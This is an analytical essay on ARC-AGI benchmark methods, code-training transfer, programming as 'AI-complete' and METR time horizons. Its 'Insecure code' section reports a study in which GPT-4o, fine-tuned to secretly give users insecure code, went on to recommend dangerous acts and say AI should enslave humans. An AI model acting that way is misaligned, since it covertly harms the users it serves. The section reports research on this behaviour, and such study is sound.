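By September, Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang had each built an evolutionary system around xAI's Grok-4. Such a system generates candidate solutions, scores them on the examples, and has the model revise or combine the best ones. Berman had evolved Python programs for the first version of the benchmark, but he switched to English instructions for the second. He explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that Grok-4 first writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. If none is perfect, it revises each of the top five separately. If those fail too, it writes five new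 sets after seeing the best five together. So a puzzle takes at most 40 attempts, compared with Greenblatt's 8,000.

A rule like "the shape falls until it hits something" is easy to write in English but tedious to write in Python. But a computer can't run English, so a language model has to apply the instructions to the example grids. If the result is wrong, the instructions may be wrong, or the model may have followed them badly. Berman's system counts as program search only if English instructions count as a program even though the model running them makes mistakes.

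Pang kept using Python, and his system saves useful programs in a library that it can draw on for later puzzles, much as DreamCoder did. It scored 26.0% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $3.97 each, while Berman's scored 29.4% at $30.40 each. Both did much better than Grok-4 alone, which scored about 16%. Python was nearly as effective as English, at about an eighth of the cost.

SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, also trains the language model on its own search. Most programs in a search fail, but a failed program is still the right answer to a different puzzle. Suppose the task is to flip a grid from left to right, and the model writes a program that flips it from top to bottom. Replacing the intended outputs with the program's outputs turns the task into one that the program solves correctly. Training on such examples makes the model a better guide for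 the next round of search. ARC Prize (2025) reports that SOAR brought open-source models up to 52% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, without a hand-made language or a collection of human solutions.

At the end of 2025, the company Poetiq applied a refinement loop to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The loop raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle, or from about $2.60 to $57 per puzzle solved. The result shows that the model could solve many more puzzles than it did on a single run, but that the extra search was expensive.

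### Networks that write no programs

NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, had to work within Kaggle's limits, which ruled out long chains of reasoning. The team therefore used language models beforehand to create a large collection of practice puzzles, and trained smaller models on them. According to NVIDIA, whose researchers built the system, the final models only had to recognise and adapt patterns rather than run a full program search. The models also trained on the examples in each new puzzle. NVARC scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 each, close to Pang's score on a different set, for about a twentieth of the cost.

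Some of the other networks were extremely small. A large language model has hundreds of billions of weights, while the Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million. It keeps a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times, then uses them to improve the draft. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

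CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 weights and is not trained before it is given a puzzle. It starts with random weights and uses gradient descent to look for the shortest description of that puzzle, a practical version of the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary gaming graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and about 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

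These methods have become much cheaper and better. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, with the entire run costing 67 cents. Cognizant's model, which has 75 million weights, reached about 76% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in September 2026, and eight such models together reached 80%. On ARC-AGI-2, Vakde's network scored only 7% and one of Cognizant's models 17%. Vakde notes that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 more often combines several rules in one puzzle, which seems to be where small networks struggle.

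Chollet and colleagues nevertheless describe these networks as a kind of program synthesis. They say a refinement loop can improve a program written in Python, in English or in the weights of a network, and that training on a new puzzle is a search for weights that solve it. This is a reasonable way to describe what the methods have in common. But if any weights that solve a puzzle count as a program, every successful solver does program synthesis by definition, and no result could count against Chollet's original idea. His idea was the more specific one that networks would need help from a search over discrete programs.

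### A search with no neural network

Case and Danger built AlexNot, which uses rules to guide its search for compressing programs and contains no neural network. It produces a range of possible answers with approximate probabilities, rather than a single best guess.

AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. It could attempt almost 900,000 puzzles for the price of one of Poetiq's answers. The result is remarkable for a method most researchers had given up on, particularly since the benchmark's designers had tried to remove everything that brute force could solve. Case and Danger put it on a par with the top three contest entries of 2025, but those entries were scored on the private puzzles, so the comparison is generous to AlexNot.

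AlexNot is fast enough to run alongside NVARC within the contest's time limit, and together they scored 31.53% on Kaggle. NVARC alone had scored about 28% on Kaggle's public leaderboard, so AlexNot, the symbolic part, probably added about 4 points rather than the 7 suggested by NVARC's score of 24.03% on the private puzzles. Even a modest gain fits the earlier finding that program writers and grid predictors solve different puzzles.

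| System | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle | How it represents a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman | Semi-private | 29.4% | $30.40 | English instructions |
| Pang | Semi-private | 26.0% | $3.97 | Python |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 | Chain of thought |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | Semi-private | 54% | $31 | Repeatedly revised answers |
| NVARC | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 | Network weights |
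| AlexNot | Public | 13.33% | $0.000035 | Symbolic programs |

General models soon outscored all of these. The best commercial model of December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and reasoning models passed 90% during 2026. The Decoder described both older versions of the benchmark as effectively saturated by March, and attributed this mostly to scaffolding, the software that organises a model's attempts. Training on similar puzzles probably helped too, as ARC Prize suspects.

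### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 were meant to be harder to prepare for. When they came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder reports that a model with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so people were then supplying much of the strategy.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in September with ARC Prize's Standard harness, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had already argued that this difference affects scores. It reported that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol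 completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

For Astra, keeping its reasoning mattered more than how much it reasoned. ARC Prize tested the model at six reasoning settings. With the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, they ranged from 96.7%, at the setting called "none", to 99.9%. The best run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

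In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) stresses this gap and reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. "Not the model" goes too far, since no harness had brought an earlier model close to 99.9%. But people remember their reasoning between moves when they play these games, so it isn't obvious that the Standard harness is the fairer test. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions.

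Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found an almost all-or-nothing pattern: once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when they eventually won. Such efficient play is what one would expect from a player that has found the rule, since one that was slowly improving its guesses would probably waste more moves.

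In one game, Astra wrote itself the note "rotate=(49,18)", meaning that clicking at that position rotates a mechanism. A plan in the same game reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to the parts coloured 8 and 10. ARC Prize calls this an algebraic shorthand rather than a full programming language. Other models had written similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and compact.

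PRO-LONG, an outside team's harness, lets the model run code. Astra used it to write board-reading tools, models of the game's state, search algorithms and planners, as well as small software libraries for the longer games. Human testers had no such tools, so these runs measure the model and its software together. Astra was also doing program search in the literal sense, because it wrote a simulator from its observations and then searched it for a winning sequence of moves.

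Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games are at or near the maximum. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) says that ARC Prize confirmed a score of 100%, but doesn't specify the harness, so the improvement could be as small as a tenth of a point. It also reports that the new model did no better than the old one on an index of coding ability, and that users complained of it going in circles on long tasks.

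ARC Prize doesn't seem to have released ARC-AGI-4 by early December 2026. In April, onpagenews' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026) relayed a job advertisement for the project. Case and Danger describe the benchmark's planned subject as open-ended innovation, but ARC Prize has said only that it is exploring how to test for this and for an AI's ability to improve itself.

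### Did language models replace program search or absorb it?

On one reading of this history, general language models made dedicated program search unnecessary. Every search system raised the score of the model inside it, but within months a newer model did better without search. Grok-4 with Berman's search reached 29.4% in September 2025. Before the end of the year, Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% without it, for less than a thirtieth of the cost. Astra scored 99.9% in a harness with no tools for running code.

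The other reading is that the models succeed because they construct programs themselves. Chollet and colleagues regard a chain of thought as a program in ordinary language, and the models propose rules, check them against the examples and revise them. In one excerpt, Claude Opus 4.5 writes that its solution may break one of the puzzle's constraints and that it will look at the grid again. Astra's shorthand and its PRO-LONG simulators fit this reading even better.

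Both readings could be true, because one is about what engineers have to build and the other is about what happens inside the model. The first reading is right about the engineering for these benchmarks when only the score matters. If cost matters too, dedicated methods are still competitive on easier puzzles. AlexNot suggests that people stopped working on some of these methods too early. It is also hard to know how much hidden search a commercial model does. In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues predicted that companies would build refinement loops into their products, where users couldn't see them.

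The evidence about what happens inside the models is much weaker. A model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer. Two versions of Gemini 3 solved the same ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, one using 96 tokens of reasoning and the other 138,000. A model can hardly propose and reject many programs in 96 tokens, so at least some puzzles seem to need no visible search. Astra's shorthand notes are also limited evidence of how it reaches its answers. They matter most in the Standard harness, where the model has little else to rely on, but its best scores came from the Provider Adapter, which preserves reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI can read.

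To test whether the notes matter, a researcher could edit Astra's note between two moves so that "rotate" pointed to the position of a different control, without changing the screen. If Astra plays by following its notes, it should click in the wrong place when it next tries to rotate the mechanism. If it clicks in the right place anyway, the rule it is using must be somewhere else. Only the first click after the edit counts, since a capable player would soon correct the mistake. The researcher would also need to make harmless edits, such as renaming "rotate" to "turn" throughout, to check that Astra's play isn't disrupted by just any change. OpenAI could run a similar test on the hidden reasoning, where the answer matters most.

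That would still leave open whether constructing programs is necessary or just one of several ways to succeed. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison of program writers and grid predictors with much larger models. They would train two copies of one model on the same puzzles with equal computing power, rewarding one for writing programs that produce the right grid and the other for producing the grid directly, with no written reasoning. They would then test both on new puzzles that combine two, three and six rules. If the program writer's lead grows with the number of rules, Chollet was right that unfamiliar problems require exact, reusable steps. If the two perform equally well throughout, a network can do without written programs, though it might still have learned something equivalent in its weights.

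## Does learning to write code make a model better at other things?

Training on code makes language models better at some tasks that involve no programming, mainly arithmetic and tasks with a strict output format. The gains are mostly modest, and models trained on code in place of other text tend to answer factual questions less accurately. Researchers call it "transfer" when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Few experiments have fully isolated transfer from code by comparing models that differ only in how much code they trained on.

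### Why code might help

A program states every step, whereas a recipe can tell the cook to "season to taste". Programs also contain long dependencies. A value set on line 3 may decide what happens on line 300, so a model has to keep track of it to predict the later line well. Code also has an exact meaning, whereas "I saw the man with the telescope" has two. Finally, a computer can check what a program does, which lets developers use verifiable rewards. Checking matters only in later training, when a reward depends on it, but the other three properties could help even a model that only predicts existing code.

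Eiso Kant, co-founder of the company Poolside, told the World Economic Forum that Poolside had decided to pursue AGI by focusing first on models' ability to write code, build software and reason. *First Code, Then AGI*, an episode of the podcast Chain of Thought with Kant and his co-founder Jason Warner, presents specialising in code as a direct path to AGI. The founders' main method is reinforcement learning with feedback from running the code.

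This strategy could succeed without any transfer if Poolside later trained its models directly on everything else. Kant also names reasoning as a separate target, so if a Poolside model reasoned well, that wouldn't show it had learned to do so from code.

### Code in pretraining

Developers have been putting more code into the data for pretraining, a model's first and usually largest round of training. About 17% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 3 was code, up from 4.5% for Llama 2.

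*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared a new model trained on text and Python with an existing model trained only on text. Both had 2.6 billion weights. The model trained on code scored higher on analogies (36.1% against 32.2%) and logic (40.9% against 36.4%), and the two were almost equal in science. The logic scores match 9 and 8 correct answers out of 22, so that gain may be a single question. The code model was also trained on more data, about 42 billion tokens rather than 26.5 billion, and extra data of any kind might have helped.

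In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of data constant. In their simplest test, they trained six 470-million-weight models on 200 billion tokens each and varied the share of code. The model with 25% code did 3.4% better at reasoning in ordinary language than the one with none, but 3.4% worse on world knowledge. These are relative changes, so a 3.4% gain would raise a score of 50% to 51.7%. The model with 75% code did 31% worse on knowledge, and the model trained only on code was also 18.3% worse at reasoning.

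Their headline figure, an 8.2% gain in reasoning, comes from a different model, trained first on equal parts code and text and then mostly on text. Another model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. It scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, despite having seen less than half as much text. This is strong evidence of transfer from code to reasoning, although a fifth of the "code" in the first stage was markup, such as web pages and formatted documents, which can contain a lot of prose.

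In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) used even smaller models, with 374 million weights, but repeated each run five times. In one design, code replaced some of the text. In the other, every model was trained on the same 132 billion tokens of text, and some were also trained on code. In both designs, training on code made the models better at arithmetic, especially with longer numbers, and at translating sentences into logical notation. It also made them worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, at working out what a speaker is hinting at, and at general knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has.

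Petty and colleagues also used a collection of about 200 varied tasks, leaving out those about programming. In the design where code replaced text, code significantly increased both the spread of the effects and the size of the best gains on the multiple-choice tasks, but the average effect was not significant. Code made these models' performance more uneven, with little sign of a general improvement.

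### Is it the code or the explanations around it?

Much of what researchers count as code comes with explanations. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, separated standalone programs, with their comments removed, from documents that mix code with prose, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They removed only the standalone programs from a model's pretraining data and replaced them with more of the remaining data.

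The model that kept the programs was much better at programming but scored 14% lower on mathematics on average. It was 23% worse on MATH, a set of competition problems, and about equal on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Zhao and colleagues conclude that executable code does not improve reasoning in general, and that earlier studies may have credited it with gains that came from the mixed documents.

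Part of the loss in mathematics is probably due to training on less of it. Suppose a training mixture is 20% code and 10% mathematics. If developers remove the code and scale up the rest, mathematics becomes 12.5% of the mixture, so the model without code trains on a quarter more of it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the effect of swapping one kind of data for another.

The effect is also less consistent than they suggest. They repeated the experiment with four other models, two of them ordinary networks and two "mixture-of-experts" networks, which send each token to a few of their many subnetworks.

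| Model | MATH500, with code | MATH500, without | OlympiadBench, with code | OlympiadBench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 22.8% | 25.6% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 billion weights | 38.0% | 45.4% | 15.6% | 12.9% |
| 16 experts | 24.0% | 27.0% | 14.2% | 10.8% |
| 32 experts | 26.4% | 33.6% | 10.2% | 9.3% |

All four did worse with code on MATH500, a selection of the MATH problems, but better with code on the harder OlympiadBench, where the main model had done 47% worse. This makes the MATH result look solid but weakens the broader claim that code makes models worse at difficult mathematics.

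Zhao and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from ordinary text and used it to pick out mathematical documents structured like code. These documents split a problem into cases and subgoals, set out on separate lines. Replacing some of the ordinary mathematics with them raised scores on MATH by 23% and lowered scores on GSM8K by 6%, with almost no loss in programming. The documents contain no programs, so their structure may have helped. They are also about five times as long as the items in a standard mathematics collection, so the extra detail may have helped too.

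In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found that structure matters, this time when fine-tuning pretrained models. In 3,331 runs on models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, they damaged or rewrote the code in the training examples. Deleting the spaces or otherwise disrupting the layout did more harm than giving variables meaningless names or scrambling the comments. For tasks other than writing code, pseudocode and flowcharts were often as good as real programs. Code with absurd or misleading comments also remained competitive.

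These results are evidence against the idea that code helps mainly because its meaning is exact, since nobody can run a flowchart written for human readers. Explicit steps don't seem to be enough either, because the models generally did worst when Waheed and colleagues rewrote the programs as numbered steps in plain English. Code may help because its layout shows how the parts of a solution depend on one another, and programs are only one source of such layouts.

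### Knowledge, writing and judgment

The most consistent negative result is a loss of knowledge, because programs contain very little about subjects such as history. When Zhao and colleagues removed code from the training data of a model with 5 billion weights, its score on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, rose from 52.0% to 53.8%.

Training on code also seems to weaken practical common sense. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models with a billion weights trained on nine mixtures that were 25%, 35% or 45% code. Models trained on more code tended to score lower on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues (a correlation of −0.94), and on PIQA, which asks practical questions about physical objects (−0.77). Zhao and colleagues found losses of about 2% on the same two tests. With only nine mixtures, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in either direction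 to be statistically significant, so the losses on HellaSwag and PIQA are believable, but a gain on a test of social reasoning (0.51) may be chance.

There is much less evidence about writing. Aryabumi and colleagues had a language model compare answers to 200 open-ended requests. Models trained on code beat the text-only model by 6.6 percentage points, or about 13 requests. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the language model that judged the answers has its own biases.

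Judgment is even harder to test. Among these experiments, the closest test is the Chinese legal examination that Ma and colleagues used, where training on code raised the score from 27.0% to 28.7%. But a multiple-choice examination doesn't measure whether a model can notice when a client is asking the wrong question, which a lawyer also needs to do.

### Code in later training

Fine-tuning on code has had mixed results. When Ma and colleagues added code to the instructions used to fine-tune their text-only model, its legal score rose by about a point and its analogy score fell by almost two. Waheed and colleagues compared four versions of each of 14 models: one left alone, one fine-tuned on code, one on ordinary language and one on both. One of the two versions fine-tuned with code came first on 64% of the language tasks and on 86% of the tasks in mathematics and understanding code. If code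 made no difference, one of those two would still come first about half the time, so the advantage is slight in language but substantial in mathematics and understanding code.

The complexity of the code a model is trained on can affect how much its reasoning improves. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on sets of 8,087 examples. The sets differed in complexity, measured by the number of lines in a program or the number of separate paths through it. Reasoning improved most with code of intermediate complexity, though the pattern varied from model to model.

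Junlong Li and colleagues had more encouraging results in 2025 with a method called CodeI/O. They gave models a function and an input and asked for the output, or gave the function and an output and asked for an input that would produce it. The models reasoned in ordinary language rather than writing programs, and a computer could check their answers. Training on millions of these exercises brought modest improvements in science, logic, mathematics and common sense. Learning to trace what a program does may therefore help a model with other tasks more than learning to write one.

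Reinforcement learning is closer to what Poolside proposes. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) used it to train open models in six areas, and found that performance in mathematics, code and science improved with training in other areas. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly with training on those same tasks. They suggest the difference comes from pretraining data, which already contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science. If they are right, training on code can bring out mathematical skill that a model partly has, but helps much less with skills that were rare in its pretraining.

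The training method may matter as much as the subject. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains didn't transfer to other areas. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generally improved in other areas too, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. If training on code has similar effects, Poolside's preference for reinforcement learning is sensible.

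### Insecure code

Narrow training on code can change a model's behaviour widely, but the change isn't always an improvement. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes without warning the user. Afterwards the model sometimes gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended dangerous activities and said that AI should enslave humans. On a set of questions chosen to reveal this behaviour, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did.

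Secure code had no such effect, and neither did insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The code requested for the class was just as insecure, so the effect apparently depended on the assistant secretly harming the person it was supposed to help. Betley and colleagues produced a similar effect with lists of numbers that had sinister associations, so code isn't necessary.

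This is good evidence that fine-tuning on one narrow task can affect a model's behaviour everywhere, but poor evidence that programming skill transfers to other tasks, because the model didn't become better at anything outside programming. One possible explanation is that it could already play a malicious character, and the training made that character more likely to appear. Learning to plan a journey or read a contract well would require abilities that a model may not already have. A company that follows the "code first" strategy should still test its models for changes in behaviour on tasks unrelated to code.

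### The contest programmer

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads the laboratory SSI, gave a popular explanation of why coding skill might not transfer to other tasks. In November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he asked Patel to imagine two students. One practises contest programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

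He was trying to explain why models do so well on hard tests but make strange mistakes in ordinary use. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

The studies support part of this comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that practice in one area can leave others almost unchanged, and most of the models that Huan and colleagues examined resemble the first student. But both studies also found transfer, especially with reinforcement learning, so the comparison is too pessimistic as a general rule. The pretraining experiments hardly test it, because their models were trained on ordinary software rather than drilled on contest problems.

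In Sutskever's comparison, the second student does better because of prior ability, not because of practising less. When Patel asked what that student had done before the 100 hours of practice, Sutskever answered that such people simply have "it". If the first student had stopped after 100 hours, he would have been a worse programmer with the same prospects. Reaching a high standard with little practice is a sign of efficient learning, which is close to how Chollet defines intelligence. A model's contest score is therefore weak evidence of its other abilities, but contest practice may still have wider benefits.

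A direct test would be to train copies of one model by reinforcement learning on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 contest problems, then test each copy on repairing real software and on tasks without code. If Sutskever is right, the contest scores will keep rising long after scores on the other tasks have levelled off.

### From small models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. Aryabumi and colleagues found the same broad pattern at 470 million and 2.8 billion weights, which is reassuring but covers only a sixfold difference in size. Small models also score so low on hard tests that a gain may amount to only a few more correct answers. Zhao and colleagues assembled 10 trillion tokens, but their models were probably trained on far fewer. Their published training schedule has 24,000 steps of 2,048 passages each,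 which would cover all the data only if the passages averaged about 200,000 tokens.

Most of the pretraining experiments hold the total amount of data fixed, so adding code means removing something else. A frontier developer that has already used nearly all the good text it can find may instead add code without removing any text, and its model would then lose less knowledge. The design in which Petty and colleagues kept the text constant is closer to this situation. Code still made those models worse at some language tasks, though perhaps only because they were so small.

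AI companies could answer the question for their own models, but they don't publish their training mixtures. Sutskever has heard that they all have teams producing new tasks for reinforcement learning, and he suspects that public benchmarks inspire many of these tasks. A frontier model that programs very well and also drafts good contracts may have learned to draft them from code, from contracts in its pretraining data, or from thousands of reinforcement learning tasks in contract drafting.

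## Does skill at programming imply skill at everything else?

A model's skill at programming might predict its other abilities well, whether or not practice at code improves them. It seems to predict skill at mathematics and other reasoning with checkable answers fairly well, but it is a much poorer predictor for work such as operating software by looking at the screen. For most jobs, nobody has measured how well it predicts performance.

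### Is programming "AI-complete"?

Researchers informally call a task "AI-complete" if a machine would need general intelligence to do it fully. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete", which describes a class of hard problems in computer science. Any NP-complete problem can be converted into any other, so a fast method for one would yield a fast method for all of them. Similarly, a machine that fully mastered one AI-complete task could supposedly do anything else that takes intelligence. Mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete, but the claim that a task is AI-complete is usually little more than a strong hunch.

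The argument for including programming in this category is that people write software about every subject, from payroll to heart surgery, and have to understand the subject to write it well. A programmer can turn any exactly stated procedure into a program, and programs can operate any digital tool. A perfect programmer could therefore do anything that people do with computers.

A simple method converts other tasks into programming tasks. For example, instead of writing a letter of condolence, a machine can write a program that prints a suitable letter. The program needs only a print command and the text of the letter. A machine that could do *every* programming task could do this one, so it could write good letters. The same method works for legal opinions and medical advice.

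In this very broad sense, programming is AI-complete. But all the difficulty is in writing the letter, and knowing how to use the print command doesn't help with that. The usual coding benchmarks don't include tasks like this, so a high score on them is no evidence that a system can write the letter.

### What programmers need to know

Good programmers often rely on other people's understanding of a subject. To write payroll software, a programmer can ask an accountant for the overtime rules without knowing why they exist. But if the accountant forgets to mention public holidays, a good programmer will notice and ask. Noticing takes some understanding of how people work and get paid, which comes closer to supporting the claim that skill at programming implies skill at everything else.

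Coding tests mostly leave out deciding what a program should do, because a fair test has to give complete instructions. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an extreme case, a benchmark called MirrorCode. Epoch, which researches AI progress, developed it with the testing group METR. Models work alone for up to weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. This is extremely hard programming, but the original program already shows what the new one should do. By July 2026 the best model scored 56%.

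A computer with enough time and memory can run any algorithm, but somebody has to find the algorithm first. An ordinary laptop can identify birds by their songs, yet nobody could write down exact rules for doing it. Programmers can instead write software that learns from recordings, but then they need a lot of recordings and somebody who knows birds to label them. For other work, such as calming an angry customer, even the goal is hard to state exactly, and no automatic check would let a program try fifty replies and keep the best.

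The claim that code can operate digital tools is more useful in practice. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that agents now produce 3D content by writing programs for modelling software and game engines instead of dragging shapes with a mouse. But an agent that can operate a tool may still lack the judgment to use it well. A short program can email every customer of a company, but deciding whether to send the email is harder. Many applications are also hard to control with code, so the agent has to work from the screen as a person would.

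### What happened to earlier AI-complete tasks

Computer vision, language understanding and translation have all been proposed as AI-complete problems. The argument for translation was similar to the one for programming. To translate "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big" into French, a translator has to choose between a masculine and a feminine word for "it", which requires knowing that large things don't fit into small ones. Texts also cover every subject, so translating them can require knowledge of any subject.

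Translation programs nevertheless became good enough for everyday use while they could do almost nothing else. Language models now translate well too, as one ability among many. Someone could still defend the claim that translation requires general intelligence by saying that neither kind of system translates *fully*, since both may still ruin a poem. But then the claim doesn't help us judge a system that does 90% of a task. Similarly, a model that writes excellent code in most situations might have general intelligence, or it might be able to do most programming tasks without it.

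Blaise Agüera y Arcas's claim that predicting language is "AGI-complete" is more plausible, since ordinary text covers far more of life than programs do, and models trained on it have turned out to be broad. But their training text also includes a great deal of code. If he is right, mastering language could make a model both broad and good at programming, but it wouldn't follow that a system specialised in programming would be broad.

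### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, introduced the time horizon, a common scale that helps in comparing skill at programming with other skills. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates their success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, and the agent may finish much faster than the person did.

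If *t* is the length of a task in human time and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

odds of success = e^(*β* × log₂(*h*/*t*))

Here *β* describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are 1 to 1. On METR's tasks *β* averages about 0.6, so the odds multiply by about 1.8 (e^0.6) each time the task length halves. A task a fifth as long as the horizon has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success. METR's measured 80% horizons are likewise roughly a fifth as long as its 50% horizons.

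The same curve reaches 99% only for tasks about 1/200 as long as the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours and a 99% horizon of about five minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The five-minute figure is therefore only a rough estimate, but an employer who can't easily check the agent's work would care more about it than about the 16-hour figure.

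A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) got the same long-run figure after revising the set of tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extrapolates METR's measurements and finds that agents would reach 80% success on month-long tasks between September 2028 and August 2030, and on year-long tasks between January 2030 and August 2032. The paper stresses that these dates don't show when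 agents could reliably build and maintain a whole product.

Even within software, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day of an experienced engineer's work. The people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand, so they are more like new employees or freelancers. Someone who has worked on the same code for years could finish some of these tasks much faster. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and most jobs are messier than its tests.

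### How far the horizons extend beyond software

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same idea to nine existing benchmarks.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon of leading systems | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer visually | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
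| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | Measured by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful, because longer videos are barely harder | Not measured this way |

Skill at programming seems to predict skill at mathematics and science questions, since models' horizons for all three were in the same range. It predicted skill at visual computer use very poorly. When models could do software tasks that take people 100 minutes, their horizons there were only one to two and a half minutes. Poor mouse control may explain some of that gap, because the paper introducing OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

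If horizons double every four months, a fiftyfold gap is a delay of about two years (5.6 doublings). That would make programming a useful early sign of what models will later do on a screen. At the rate METR measured for driving, a fiftyfold improvement would take more than nine years.

These estimates are rough because, for benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR had to assume that success fell with task length as quickly as it does in its software tests. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that this isn't a safe assumption for computer use. It counted a task as hard for agents if five models averaged less than 30% on it, including partial credit. Of the tasks in the hardest category for people, 76.3% were hard for agents too, but so were 44.4% of those in the easiest category. An agent could fail a two-minute task because it misread a menu. Agents have improved a great deal since then,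 with GPT-6 Astra scoring 72.6% on a subset of the benchmark, but task length might still not determine whether they succeed.

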